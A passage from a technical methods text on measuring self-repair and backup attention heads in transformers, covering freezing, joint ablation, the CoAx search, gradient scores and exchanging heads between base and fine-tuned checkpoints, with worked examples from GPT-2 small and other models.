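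Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 therefore weakens heads that oppose the answer as well as heads that support it. The negative name-movers should be free to respond if the claim is about everything head 8.6 does in the intact model, but frozen if it is about how the head supports the correct name. Reporting both results lets readers see how much this choice matters.

### When fine-tuning changes the unembedding

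A head's frozen drop can change even if the head writes exactly the same vector as before. Under zero ablation, the drop is:

p = (h · w) / σ

Here h is the head's output, and w is the difference between the unembedding columns of the two answers, with the learned gains included. Fine-tuning can change h, w or σ. If it lengthened w by 25% without changing h or σ, p would rise from 3.0 to 3.75. The contributions of all later components to the margin would rise by the same factor, so the free drop would rise from 1.0 to 1.25 and ρ would stay at 2/3. The table would then resemble checkpoint B, although the head had not changed.

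To check for this, the researcher can recalculate p from the fine-tuned head's output using the base model's w and σ. If p returns to 3.0, the change came from w or σ rather than from the head's output. But this check can also mislead, because fine-tuning might have changed both the direction in which the model represents an answer and the unembedding that reads it. The head would then seem weaker when measured with the base model's w, even if it was just as useful in the fine-tuned model. If p increases under only one model's w and σ, the frozen drop alone can't show whether the head grew stronger.

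### Combinations that no prompt produces

Freezing combines an ablated head with outputs that later components computed while the head was intact. Ordinary prompts may never produce this combination. For example, a frozen component that normally counteracts the head keeps subtracting its usual amount from the margin even though the head's signal is gone.

When everything after the head is frozen, no later component processes an unusual input. The remaining calculation only adds stored vectors and applies a linear formula, so the head's effect does not depend on what the other components contribute. This agrees with a proof by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interactions vanish when the rest of the calculation is linear.

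Those interactions can be large when later components aren't frozen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of name-mover head 9.9 in both directions. Replacing its output in the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, while restoring its normal output in the run with three unrelated names raised the margin by 2.58.

Freezing only some of the later components brings this problem back, because the free components then receive a mixture of ablated and intact signals. One safeguard is to check that the free components' activations stay within the range they have on ordinary prompts. Repeating the comparison with a milder ablation also helps.

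## Ablating a component together with its backups

Freezing a backup stops it from responding to an ablation. A researcher can instead ablate the backup together with the primary component. If each can make up for the loss of the other, ablating both does more damage than the two separate ablations combined.

### Four runs and an excess

The experiment takes four runs on each prompt: one intact, one with only the primary set S ablated, one with only the candidate u ablated, and one with both ablated. If L is the drop in the margin from the intact run, then:

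excess = L(S and u) − L(S) − L(u)

L(S and u) − L(S) is the damage from ablating u when S is already ablated, so the excess measures how much more important u becomes without S. The excess is zero if the two effects add up, and positive if S and u are redundant.

Suppose that dormant backups supply all the compensation in the constructed example, and let U be all of these backups together.

| Checkpoint | Drop, h ablated | Drop, U ablated | Drop, both ablated | Excess | Direct effect p | Excess / p |
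|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2/3 |
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1/6 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2/3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5/6 |

In both B and C, the excess is two and a half times the base model's. In B, the signal is stronger and the backups restore the same share of it as in the base model, while in C they restore a larger share. Only dividing the excess by the direct effect distinguishes the two cases.

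A counterweight can produce the same excess as a backup. If U in the base model were a counterweight that subtracts 2.0 logits, ablating it alone would raise the margin by 2.0, a drop of −2.0. Ablating it with h would lower the margin by 1.0, so the excess would be 1.0 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 2.0. Ablating U alone distinguishes the two cases. The joint drop equals p only when the backups are dormant, so measuring p separately, with later components frozen, is safer.

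### Joint ablation in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name-movers of GPT-2 small and the eight documented backups, both separately and together. The intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the single-head drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of random heads were roughly additive. Ablating the two groups together did 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits more damage than the sum of ablating each group alone.

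The name-movers contributed 2.52 logits directly in the intact model, so the rest of the model restored about 2.24 logits. The excess for the documented backups is about a third of that. Much of the remainder probably came from other heads, including the negative name-movers. The combined direct contribution of all heads except the name-movers and backups rose from −0.77 to +0.39 logits when the name-movers were ablated.

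Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the excess for individual heads, replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. Ablating backup 10.2 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name-movers, an excess of 0.26. Ablating backup 11.2 raised the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 without the name-movers. For three other documented backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, the excess was within 0.02 of zero.

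The result for head 9.0 makes sense given its position. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, and no name-mover is in an earlier layer, so ablating the name-movers cannot change what these two heads write. Their importance can grow only if later components respond differently to their output.

Negative name-mover 10.7 had a larger excess than any of these backups. Ablating it raised the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowered the margin by 0.27 once the name-movers had been ablated, an excess of 1.52. A search for all compensating components therefore has to include heads that oppose the answer in the intact model.

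### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned joint ablation into a search for backups, called conditional co-ablation or CoAx. The researcher supplies the primary set S, and the method scores every other component u:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all tokens, z₀.
2. Ablate u alone. The change in the logits is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate S alone and record the new logits, z(S).
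4. Ablate S and u together. The change due to u is now δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes, with more probable tokens weighted more heavily. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change E, and computing E does not require knowing the correct answer.

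With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the search requires 284 evaluations of the prompt set and no gradients. It took about six seconds on one GPU, compared with six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

E measures size, not direction, so the score differs from the excess in the margin. For example, the effect of head 10.7 changes sign and shrinks in size from 1.25 to 0.27, so a score based on size would probably fall even though the excess is large. CoAx is designed to find backups and can miss counterweights.

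### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

The case for removing S first rests on a proof that a perfectly dormant backup b can look identical to an irrelevant component n. Gong and colleagues construct a model in which q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated. Both b and n have activation 1, and ablation sets the activation to 0. The logits are:

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·a_b]·w

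Here a_b is the activation of b, w is the contribution that supports the answer, and z_base is everything else. The formula does not include the activation of n.

In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a_b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a_b, (1 − q)w, is zero. The ablation effect and gradient of n are also zero, so any score computed from a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must be the same for b and n.

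With S ablated, q is 0 and the bracket equals a_b. The output is still intact because b now supplies w, but ablating b as well removes it. Ablating n still does nothing, so only b gets a positive CoAx score.

The proof does not cover scores that compare components with each other or use knowledge of the task. In the IOI circuit, heads are often backups if their activity in the intact model correlates with that of the name-movers, or if they attend to the correct name from the final position. Either signal can be used to identify the documented backups about as well as CoAx does, but neither shows whether a head would compensate.

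### Interactions among several components

A second result concerns what the change in u's effect contains. For two components, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects, as in the excess above. For three, one also subtracts the pairwise interactions, which leaves only what appears when all three are ablated. Writing I for these interactions, Gong and colleagues show that:

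δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R and u), over every non-empty subset R of S

With three name-movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one interaction among all four heads. Running the model with S ablated gives their total, so the terms don't have to be measured individually.

Higher-order interactions matter when several components can each produce the full effect alone. Suppose any one of h₁, h₂ and u is enough to supply 1 logit. Ablating any one or two of them doesn't change the logit, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers it by 1, and a search will find u only if it ablates h₁ and h₂ together.

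In the IOI circuit, a search that added up only the pairwise interactions scored 0.927 on the measure described below, nearly as high as CoAx's 0.941, but it needed twice as many runs. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel in the total, leaving a component with a low score.

### How well CoAx finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates in GPT-2 small. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so 0.5 is chance. CoAx reached 0.941, and the best ablation or gradient score from the intact model reached 0.665.

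A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backups. Only four of the top eight heads and about six of the top twenty were documented backups. Some of the others may be backups that the original list left out.

The documented list might also favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues drew it up by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, using attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and ablating heads one at a time scored 0.444. Two of the five heads, 11.1 and 11.6, were not on the documented list.

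The result depends on ablating the name-movers specifically, not just on damaging the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Ablating these sets recovered the documented backups with a ROC-AUC of only about 0.40.

Rescaling by the normalisation layers does not explain it either, since holding their scale factors at the intact values raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

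Gong and colleagues then compared the top eight heads from several methods in four further tests.

| How the eight heads were chosen | ROC-AUC | Further drop when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from documented knockout | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | – | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Effect after removing S, without subtraction | 0.758 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.47 |
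| Activity correlated with the name-movers | 0.93 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 0.15 |
| Best gradient score from the intact model | 0.665 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 | 0.47 |
| Random | – | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.24 |

The freezing test ablates the name-movers and holds the chosen heads at their intact outputs. Incompleteness is the difference between how much the full model loses and how much the circuit loses when the name-movers are ablated. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and fell to 0.24 when the CoAx heads were added. The last two columns give results for ablating the chosen heads together with the name-movers. The distance is the average difference in margin between this ablation and one that uses the documented backups in place of the chosen heads. The change on unrelated text is a KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved.

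No single test identifies the backups. The heads with the largest effect after removing S gave the lowest incompleteness, but freezing them had almost no effect. Ablating the heads chosen by the gradient score cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 71% for the documented backups, so a large drop from joint ablation can come from breaking another part of the circuit. CoAx did reasonably well on every test, although its distance of 0.99 is not much better than the 1.24 for random heads.

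### Other mechanisms and models

The evidence outside the name-mover circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary head with three prompt formats each, and compared the CoAx scores with the amount of repair each head supplied, as measured by freezing. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.20 for name-movers and induction heads, and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

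They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each, they ablated the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by CoAx. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7 across model families. But heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model averaged 6.9, and in three models the next ten induction heads did more damage than the CoAx heads. These results show that CoAx finds heads that matter for induction, but they don't show that it needed to remove S first to find them.

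### Gradient scores and cancellation

The gradient score that reached 0.665 comes from *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). It builds on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a component's output by multiplying the change in that output by the gradient of the model's loss. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

These estimates can fail when later components compensate strongly. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

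AtP\* addresses this with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which is equivalent to holding the layer at its intact value. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer causes the cancellation, blocking it reveals the component's effect. In Pythia-12B, two neurons that GradDrop recovered had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

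GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues found that it helps less when results are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary between prompts. It also can't detect a perfectly dormant backup, because the backup's gradient in the intact model is zero. When Gong and colleagues computed the same score before and after ablating the name-movers and took the difference, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. Comparing the two states therefore matters more than whether the score uses gradients or full ablations.

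### Restoring activations to find redundant inputs

Redundant components are easier to see if the experiment starts from a corrupted run, which uses an altered prompt. If a researcher ablates one input to an OR gate in a normal run, the other inputs keep the gate on. If all the inputs are off in the corrupted run, restoring any one of them turns the gate on, so each input shows an effect.

Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to classify connections. Connections found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found only by ablating belong to AND gates, which need all their inputs. Connections found both ways contribute additively. The two searches should return about the same number of connections, because if they don't, additive connections end up in the wrong class.

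The classes were checked in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For additive connections, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that backups usually restore less than the primary component contributed, so in practice the primary and its backups form an imperfect OR gate. Both searches might then find the primary, and it would count as additive.

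Restoring a component also does not show which others it is redundant with, but joint ablation can test this. The four backups that behave most like name-movers ranked between 4th and 12th when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored heads one at a time, but between 15th and 128th when they ablated them. A high rank under restoration suggests that a head is redundant with something, yet three of the four had almost no excess with the name-movers.

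### A protocol for two checkpoints

To find out whether fine-tuning changed the backups, a researcher can run the search separately in each checkpoint and then exchange the results:

1. Choose the primary set S in the base model, and ablate the same set in both checkpoints.
2. Divide the prompts into a search half and a test half, and use the same halves in both checkpoints.
3. Run CoAx in each checkpoint and keep the same number of top-ranked heads. Separately list the heads with the largest excess in the margin, to catch counterweights.
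4. Compare the two checkpoints' lists with each other, and with lists from different prompt samples in a single checkpoint.
5. On the test half, measure the excess of each list in both checkpoints, along with the direct effect of S.

Step 4 shows how much disagreement to expect from noise. When Gong and colleagues changed the prompt sample, 85% of the heads that appeared on either of two top-eight lists appeared on both.

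The last step prevents a misreading of the lists. In the constructed example, h has two backups, u and v. Suppose the search keeps only the stronger backup in each checkpoint, u in the base model and v in checkpoint A.

| Backup ablated with h | Excess in base | Excess in A |
|---|---|---|
| u (found in base) | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| v (found in A) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Testing each backup in both checkpoints shows that v already compensated in the base model and did so slightly less after fine-tuning. It came first in A only because u had weakened much more. A reader who compared only the two lists might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had replaced u with v.

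CoAx scores are not comparable between checkpoints, because E depends on the intact model's probabilities. If only the two names in an IOI prompt are plausible, a change of d in the margin gives E = P(1 − P)d², where P is the probability of the correct name. P(1 − P) is about 0.028 at a margin of 3.5 and about 0.00001 at 11.56, the margin Chhabra and colleagues measured after three epochs of fine-tuning, so the same change would score about 3,000 times lower in the fine-tuned model. The scores can rank heads within a checkpoint, but comparisons of strength between checkpoints should use logits.

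S may also need a second version if a former backup has become a primary component, as head 10.10 did, because ablating the original S then leaves part of the fine-tuned model's main signal in place. Repeating the search with that head added to S in both checkpoints shows whether this matters. Ahmad and colleagues found a related effect in models with two primary neurons. At mild doses, changing both neurons together moved later units by more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately, because when only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal.

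No published study appears to have applied this protocol to a base model and its fine-tuned version. Gong and colleagues compared different models, but not two checkpoints of the same one. Chhabra and colleagues came closest. They searched for the circuit again at several stages of fine-tuning and ablated the same groups of heads in the original and fine-tuned models. Adding joint ablations and testing each model's backups in the other would complete the comparison.

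### When joint ablation misleads

Ablating more heads can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name. The excess, which is the drop from ablating both groups together minus the sum of their separate drops, was about −2.5.

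An excess from a large joint ablation can therefore reflect how a badly damaged model behaves, which fine-tuning may also change. To limit this problem, researchers can ablate small sets of equal size in both checkpoints, measure the change on unrelated text, and compare the excess with that of random sets of the same size.

A positive excess does not always mean redundancy. Negative name-mover head 10.7 does less harm without S-inhibition head 8.6, so the pair has an excess of about 0.6 even though neither head can replace the other. Interpreting the excess therefore requires knowing each head's own effect and its role in the circuit.

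Backups may also have backups. After Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers and all eight documented backups, about half of the margin remained. A researcher can add the backups found so far to S and search again, but mistakes accumulate. Adding one unrelated head to the name-movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Two backups that can fully replace each other are harder to find. If either u or v alone can restore everything lost when h is ablated, ablating h and u does no more damage than ablating h, because v takes over. The same holds for h and v, so both backups score zero. Finding them requires ablating all three, or freezing every later component and releasing one at a time. If fine-tuning disabled v, u would appear as a strong backup in the fine-tuned model even though u had not changed.

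## Exchanging components between the two checkpoints

Freezing and joint ablation measure compensation within each checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own version of the head. If the repair fraction ρ differs after fine-tuning, the later components may have changed, or the same components may be responding to a different signal. To tell these apart, a researcher can copy the head's output from one checkpoint into the other and ablate it there.

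### The crossed ablation

Let X be the checkpoint that supplies the head and Y the one that supplies everything else. For each prompt:

1. Run X and store what the head adds to the residual stream.
2. Run Y on the same prompt with the stored output in place of its own head's output. Let everything after the head recompute, and record the margin.
3. Run Y again with the head ablated, and record the margin.
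4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2.

The result is the drop for X's head in Y. If later components respond in proportion to the head's signal, the definition of self-repair from Rushing and Nanda implies:

L(X, Y) = (1 − ρ_Y) · p_X

The constructed example then gives these drops:

| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Base head, base later layers | Base head, tuned later layers | Tuned head, base later layers | Tuned head, tuned later layers |
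|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The first and last columns show the ordinary ablations. In A, the drop depends only on which later layers follow the head, so compensation explains the change. In B, it depends only on which head the model uses. In C, the new head alone would have doubled the drop, and the new later layers alone would have halved it.

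No published study seems to have run this full design, so it rests on the definitions and still needs testing on real checkpoints.

Exchanging components can correct a misreading of the frozen-versus-free table. In the earlier variant of B, the later components are unchanged and can never restore more than 2.0 logits. The drop is 1.0 with the base head and 5.5 with B's head in either checkpoint, so the whole change comes from the head, even though B's lower ρ suggests that compensation has changed.

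The same doubt applies to the instruction-tuned models that Ahmad and colleagues studied. Later units in these models restored a smaller share of the lost margin than later units in the base models did. Each checkpoint was tested with its own primary neurons, so the later units may have changed, or they may have received a different signal. Placing the base model's neuron outputs in the tuned model would help distinguish these explanations.

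"Later layers" is a simplification, because Y also supplies the layers before the head and the other heads in its layer. A backup in Y might respond differently because it now receives a different signal from an earlier component. Zero ablation uses the same replacement value for both heads, but mean ablation should use the mean from X, because Y's mean might leave part of X's signal in place or overcorrect for it.

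### Exchanging a head without ablating it

Most published exchanges stop after step 2. They test whether one checkpoint's version of a component is sufficient to change the other's answer. In the constructed example, with later components again responding in proportion, the margin would change as follows:

| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Tuned head placed in base model | Base head placed in tuned model |
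|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| C | +1.0 | −0.5 |

In A, the exchange has no effect because the two heads are identical, so the researcher would miss the change in compensation. In B, the head's direct effect has grown by 4.5 logits, but placing it in the base model raises the margin by only 1.5 logits because later components offset the rest. In C, the exchange has twice as much effect in one direction as in the other because C compensates more strongly than the base model. Asymmetric effects can therefore result from compensation in the receiving checkpoint.

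### Outputs, attention patterns and weights

A researcher can exchange a head's output, its attention pattern or its weights:

| Exchange | Taken from X | Supplied by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Everything the head adds to the stream | Everything outside the head |
| Attention pattern | How much the head attends to each position | What it reads there and how it transforms it |
| Weights | The head's own parameters | The input to the head |

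Only copying a head's weights from one checkpoint to the other separates a change in the head from a change in its input, because the head's output and attention pattern both depend on the checkpoint's earlier layers as well as the head's own weights.

For example, the head's direct effect is 7.5 in checkpoint B and 3.0 in the base model. The researcher can copy B's head weights into the base model and measure the direct effect there, with later components frozen. If the result is 7.5, the new weights are enough to produce the whole increase. If it is 3.0, they make no difference on the base model's input, so the increase depends on B's earlier layers. Copying the base model's head weights into B shows whether those earlier layers are enough by themselves.

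*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared weight copying with output exchange in base and instruction-tuned Llama models. It measured how far each exchange moved the base model's internal state towards a direction associated with following an instruction, such as writing in capital letters. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, exchanging outputs identified mainly heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights identified mainly neurons in early layers. The two lists of components overlapped little.

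Ablating a few of the heads that ranked highest in the output exchange sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of the loss. Sun and colleagues infer that these heads gather and pass on a signal that earlier neurons create. A researcher who saw only the ablation result might conclude that instruction tuning had rewritten the heads.

The choice of weights to copy also limits the conclusion. Sun and colleagues copied only a head's query and output weights, because in many recent models several heads share the same key and value weights. Their test could therefore miss a change in what a head reads from the positions it attends to. In GPT-2 each head has its own key and value weights, so a researcher can copy the query, key, value and output weights.

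A change can also originate in one set of layers and be visible in another. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies how further training changes models' judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another traced the change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle layers onwards, exchanging internal states transferred the change only at the positions after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer. Exchanging states at the final position can therefore transfer an effect that originated in the weights of much earlier layers.

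### Exchanges in earlier fine-tuning studies

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same input and transfers outputs between matching components. They used it to find which step of the entity-tracking circuit had improved in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the level of the fine-tuned models when it received their outputs from the heads that fetch the correct object. Transferring the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably.

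The experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows that the fine-tuned heads' outputs are sufficient for the improvement. It doesn't measure compensation in either model, because they transferred outputs only into the base model and did not ablate the transferred heads there.

Prakash and colleagues' appendix has ablation results that a crossed design could help explain. Ablating the 40 object-fetching heads in Llama-7B's circuit reduced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.19, where chance is 0.14. Ablating the 68 such heads in the circuit of Goat-7B, one of the arithmetic models, reduced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.41. They mention backup heads as a possible reason why the models kept some accuracy. Goat-7B may have stronger backups, but the two sets of heads also differ. Running the crossed ablation on the 27 heads in both sets would be a fairer test.

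Chhabra and colleagues instead placed the attention patterns of the fine-tuned GPT-2 small in the original model. This improved the original's performance on the IOI task, but it cannot show whether fine-tuning improved the patterns by changing the heads' own weights or by giving the heads a clearer input.

Exchanging a head's attention pattern and exchanging its full output can have opposite effects. When head 8.11's attention pattern was copied into the original model from a model fine-tuned on sentences that end with the repeated name, performance fell, but copying the head's full output raised it. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the head's overall contribution is negative, but the full output is the better guide to the overall effect because it already combines the new attention pattern with what the head reads and writes. Exchanging only the pattern creates a head that exists in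 neither checkpoint, because it applies the fine-tuned model's attention to the original model's content.

### Seventeen heads from a safer model

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 used an exchange to undo harmful fine-tuning. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version trained to give bad medical advice. The experimenter searched 1,008 units (784 heads and 224 slices of MLP layers) for outputs from the original model that would make the harmful one safe, and settled on 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which model had written them:

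| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful, with 17 heads' outputs from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |

In a similar pair of Llama models, an exchange of components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original model gave 24.

On multiple-choice medical questions, the 17 chosen heads raised the score by 8.0 logits, while 17 random heads raised it by 1.5. But the chosen heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random heads, so some of the improvement may not be specific to medical advice.

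The experimenter reports that the reverse does not work, but the reverse test added a single direction to the original model instead of using the 17 heads. This direction was the average difference between the two models' internal states. Adding it reduced the multiple-choice margin for the safe answer from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. However, 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with the random direction.

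A fairer comparison is between removing and adding the same direction. Removing it from the harmful model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6, and adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, a change of five in each case. Unsafe answers changed less evenly, falling from 12 to 5 in the harmful model and rising from 0 to 2 in the original. With only 15 questions, this difference is weak evidence of asymmetry.

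Compensation could produce a real asymmetry, as in checkpoint C, if the original model offset the harmful signal more strongly than the harmful model offset the safe signal. But the original model's later layers did not prevent the multiple-choice margin from falling by about 25 logits. If compensation kept the written answers safe, it must have acted on other prompts or later tokens, where the experiment did not measure it. One could test this by placing the harmful model's 17 head outputs in the original model, first with later components frozen and then with them free to respond.

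The experimenter instead suggests that the harmful training left the original safe behaviour in place but outweighed it, so restoring it is easier than removing it. The fine-tuning added small low-rank updates to frozen weights, and the result may not hold when training changes all the weights. The experimenter also used only one random seed and advises treating each number as a worked example rather than a measurement.

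### When head and later layers interact

Zhou's *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) came closest to the crossed design by exchanging blocks of layers. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and combined the early part of each checkpoint with the late part of each, giving four combinations. The margin was measured between the two checkpoints' preferred tokens at the first position where they disagreed.

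Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base late layers with the tuned ones raised the margin for the tuned model's token by an average of 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The difference of 1.68 logits is an interaction, meaning that the tuned late layers have a larger effect when they follow their own early layers.

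This dependence varies with training. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the tuned late layers raised the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed the tuned early layers. Zhou also trained pairs of models to give the same responses to either ordinary-language requests or made-up codes. The interaction was larger with codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

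Zhou did not ablate anything, so these interactions concern the intact margin. A crossed ablation can also show an interaction, in the size of the drop. For checkpoint C it is:

1.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = −0.5

This does not mean that C's head and later layers have adapted to each other. The drop is a product of p and 1 − ρ, so changing both factors produces an interaction in logits even if the two changes are unrelated. A better test predicts the fourth drop from the other three:

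predicted L(tuned, tuned) = L(tuned, base) · L(base, tuned) / L(base, base)

For C this gives 2.0 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 1.0, which matches the table.

Now suppose the drop is 1.0 in the base model and in both base-and-tuned combinations, but 2.5 in the tuned model. The formula predicts 1.0 for the tuned model, so neither the head alone nor the later layers alone can explain the increase. The tuned head might write a new signal that only the tuned later layers amplify, or the later components might compensate less only when they receive that signal. The mismatch could also be an artefact if each checkpoint processes the other's outputs poorly. Such an interaction needs further tests, and attributing it to either the head or the later layers would be arbitrary.

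### Checking an exchange

Replacing a head's output with its own stored output should leave every logit unchanged. Zhou ran this check on both checkpoints and reproduced their original logits exactly. The same check works for attention patterns and weights.

The output also has to enter the residual stream in the right form. A common method, used in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), replaces a head's output before its output projection. Within one model, this is equivalent to replacing it after the projection.

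 Between checkpoints, Y's projection would then transform X's values, so the researcher should apply X's projection first and transfer the result.

Even then, the two checkpoints must write in compatible directions. They probably do, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but Prakash and colleagues noted that their models could have used different directions or scales. Zhou tested for one kind of mismatch by fitting a rotation between the two checkpoints' internal states on half of the prompts. On the other half, the average interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it. For a single head, the earlier check for a changed unembedding also applies. If the head's direct effect depends greatly on which checkpoint's final normalisation and unembedding the researcher uses, all combinations should use the same ones.

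Exchanges should also run in both directions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the early and middle layers of a model that tracks a running state could drive the later layers of a weaker model, but the stronger model's later layers could not make up for the weaker model's early ones. Either test alone would have been misleading about how well the two models' layers work together.

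Finally, exchanging the same number of random heads shows how much any transfer between the checkpoints disturbs the margin. If exchanging random heads changes the crossed drops as much as exchanging h does, we can conclude little about h from the result.
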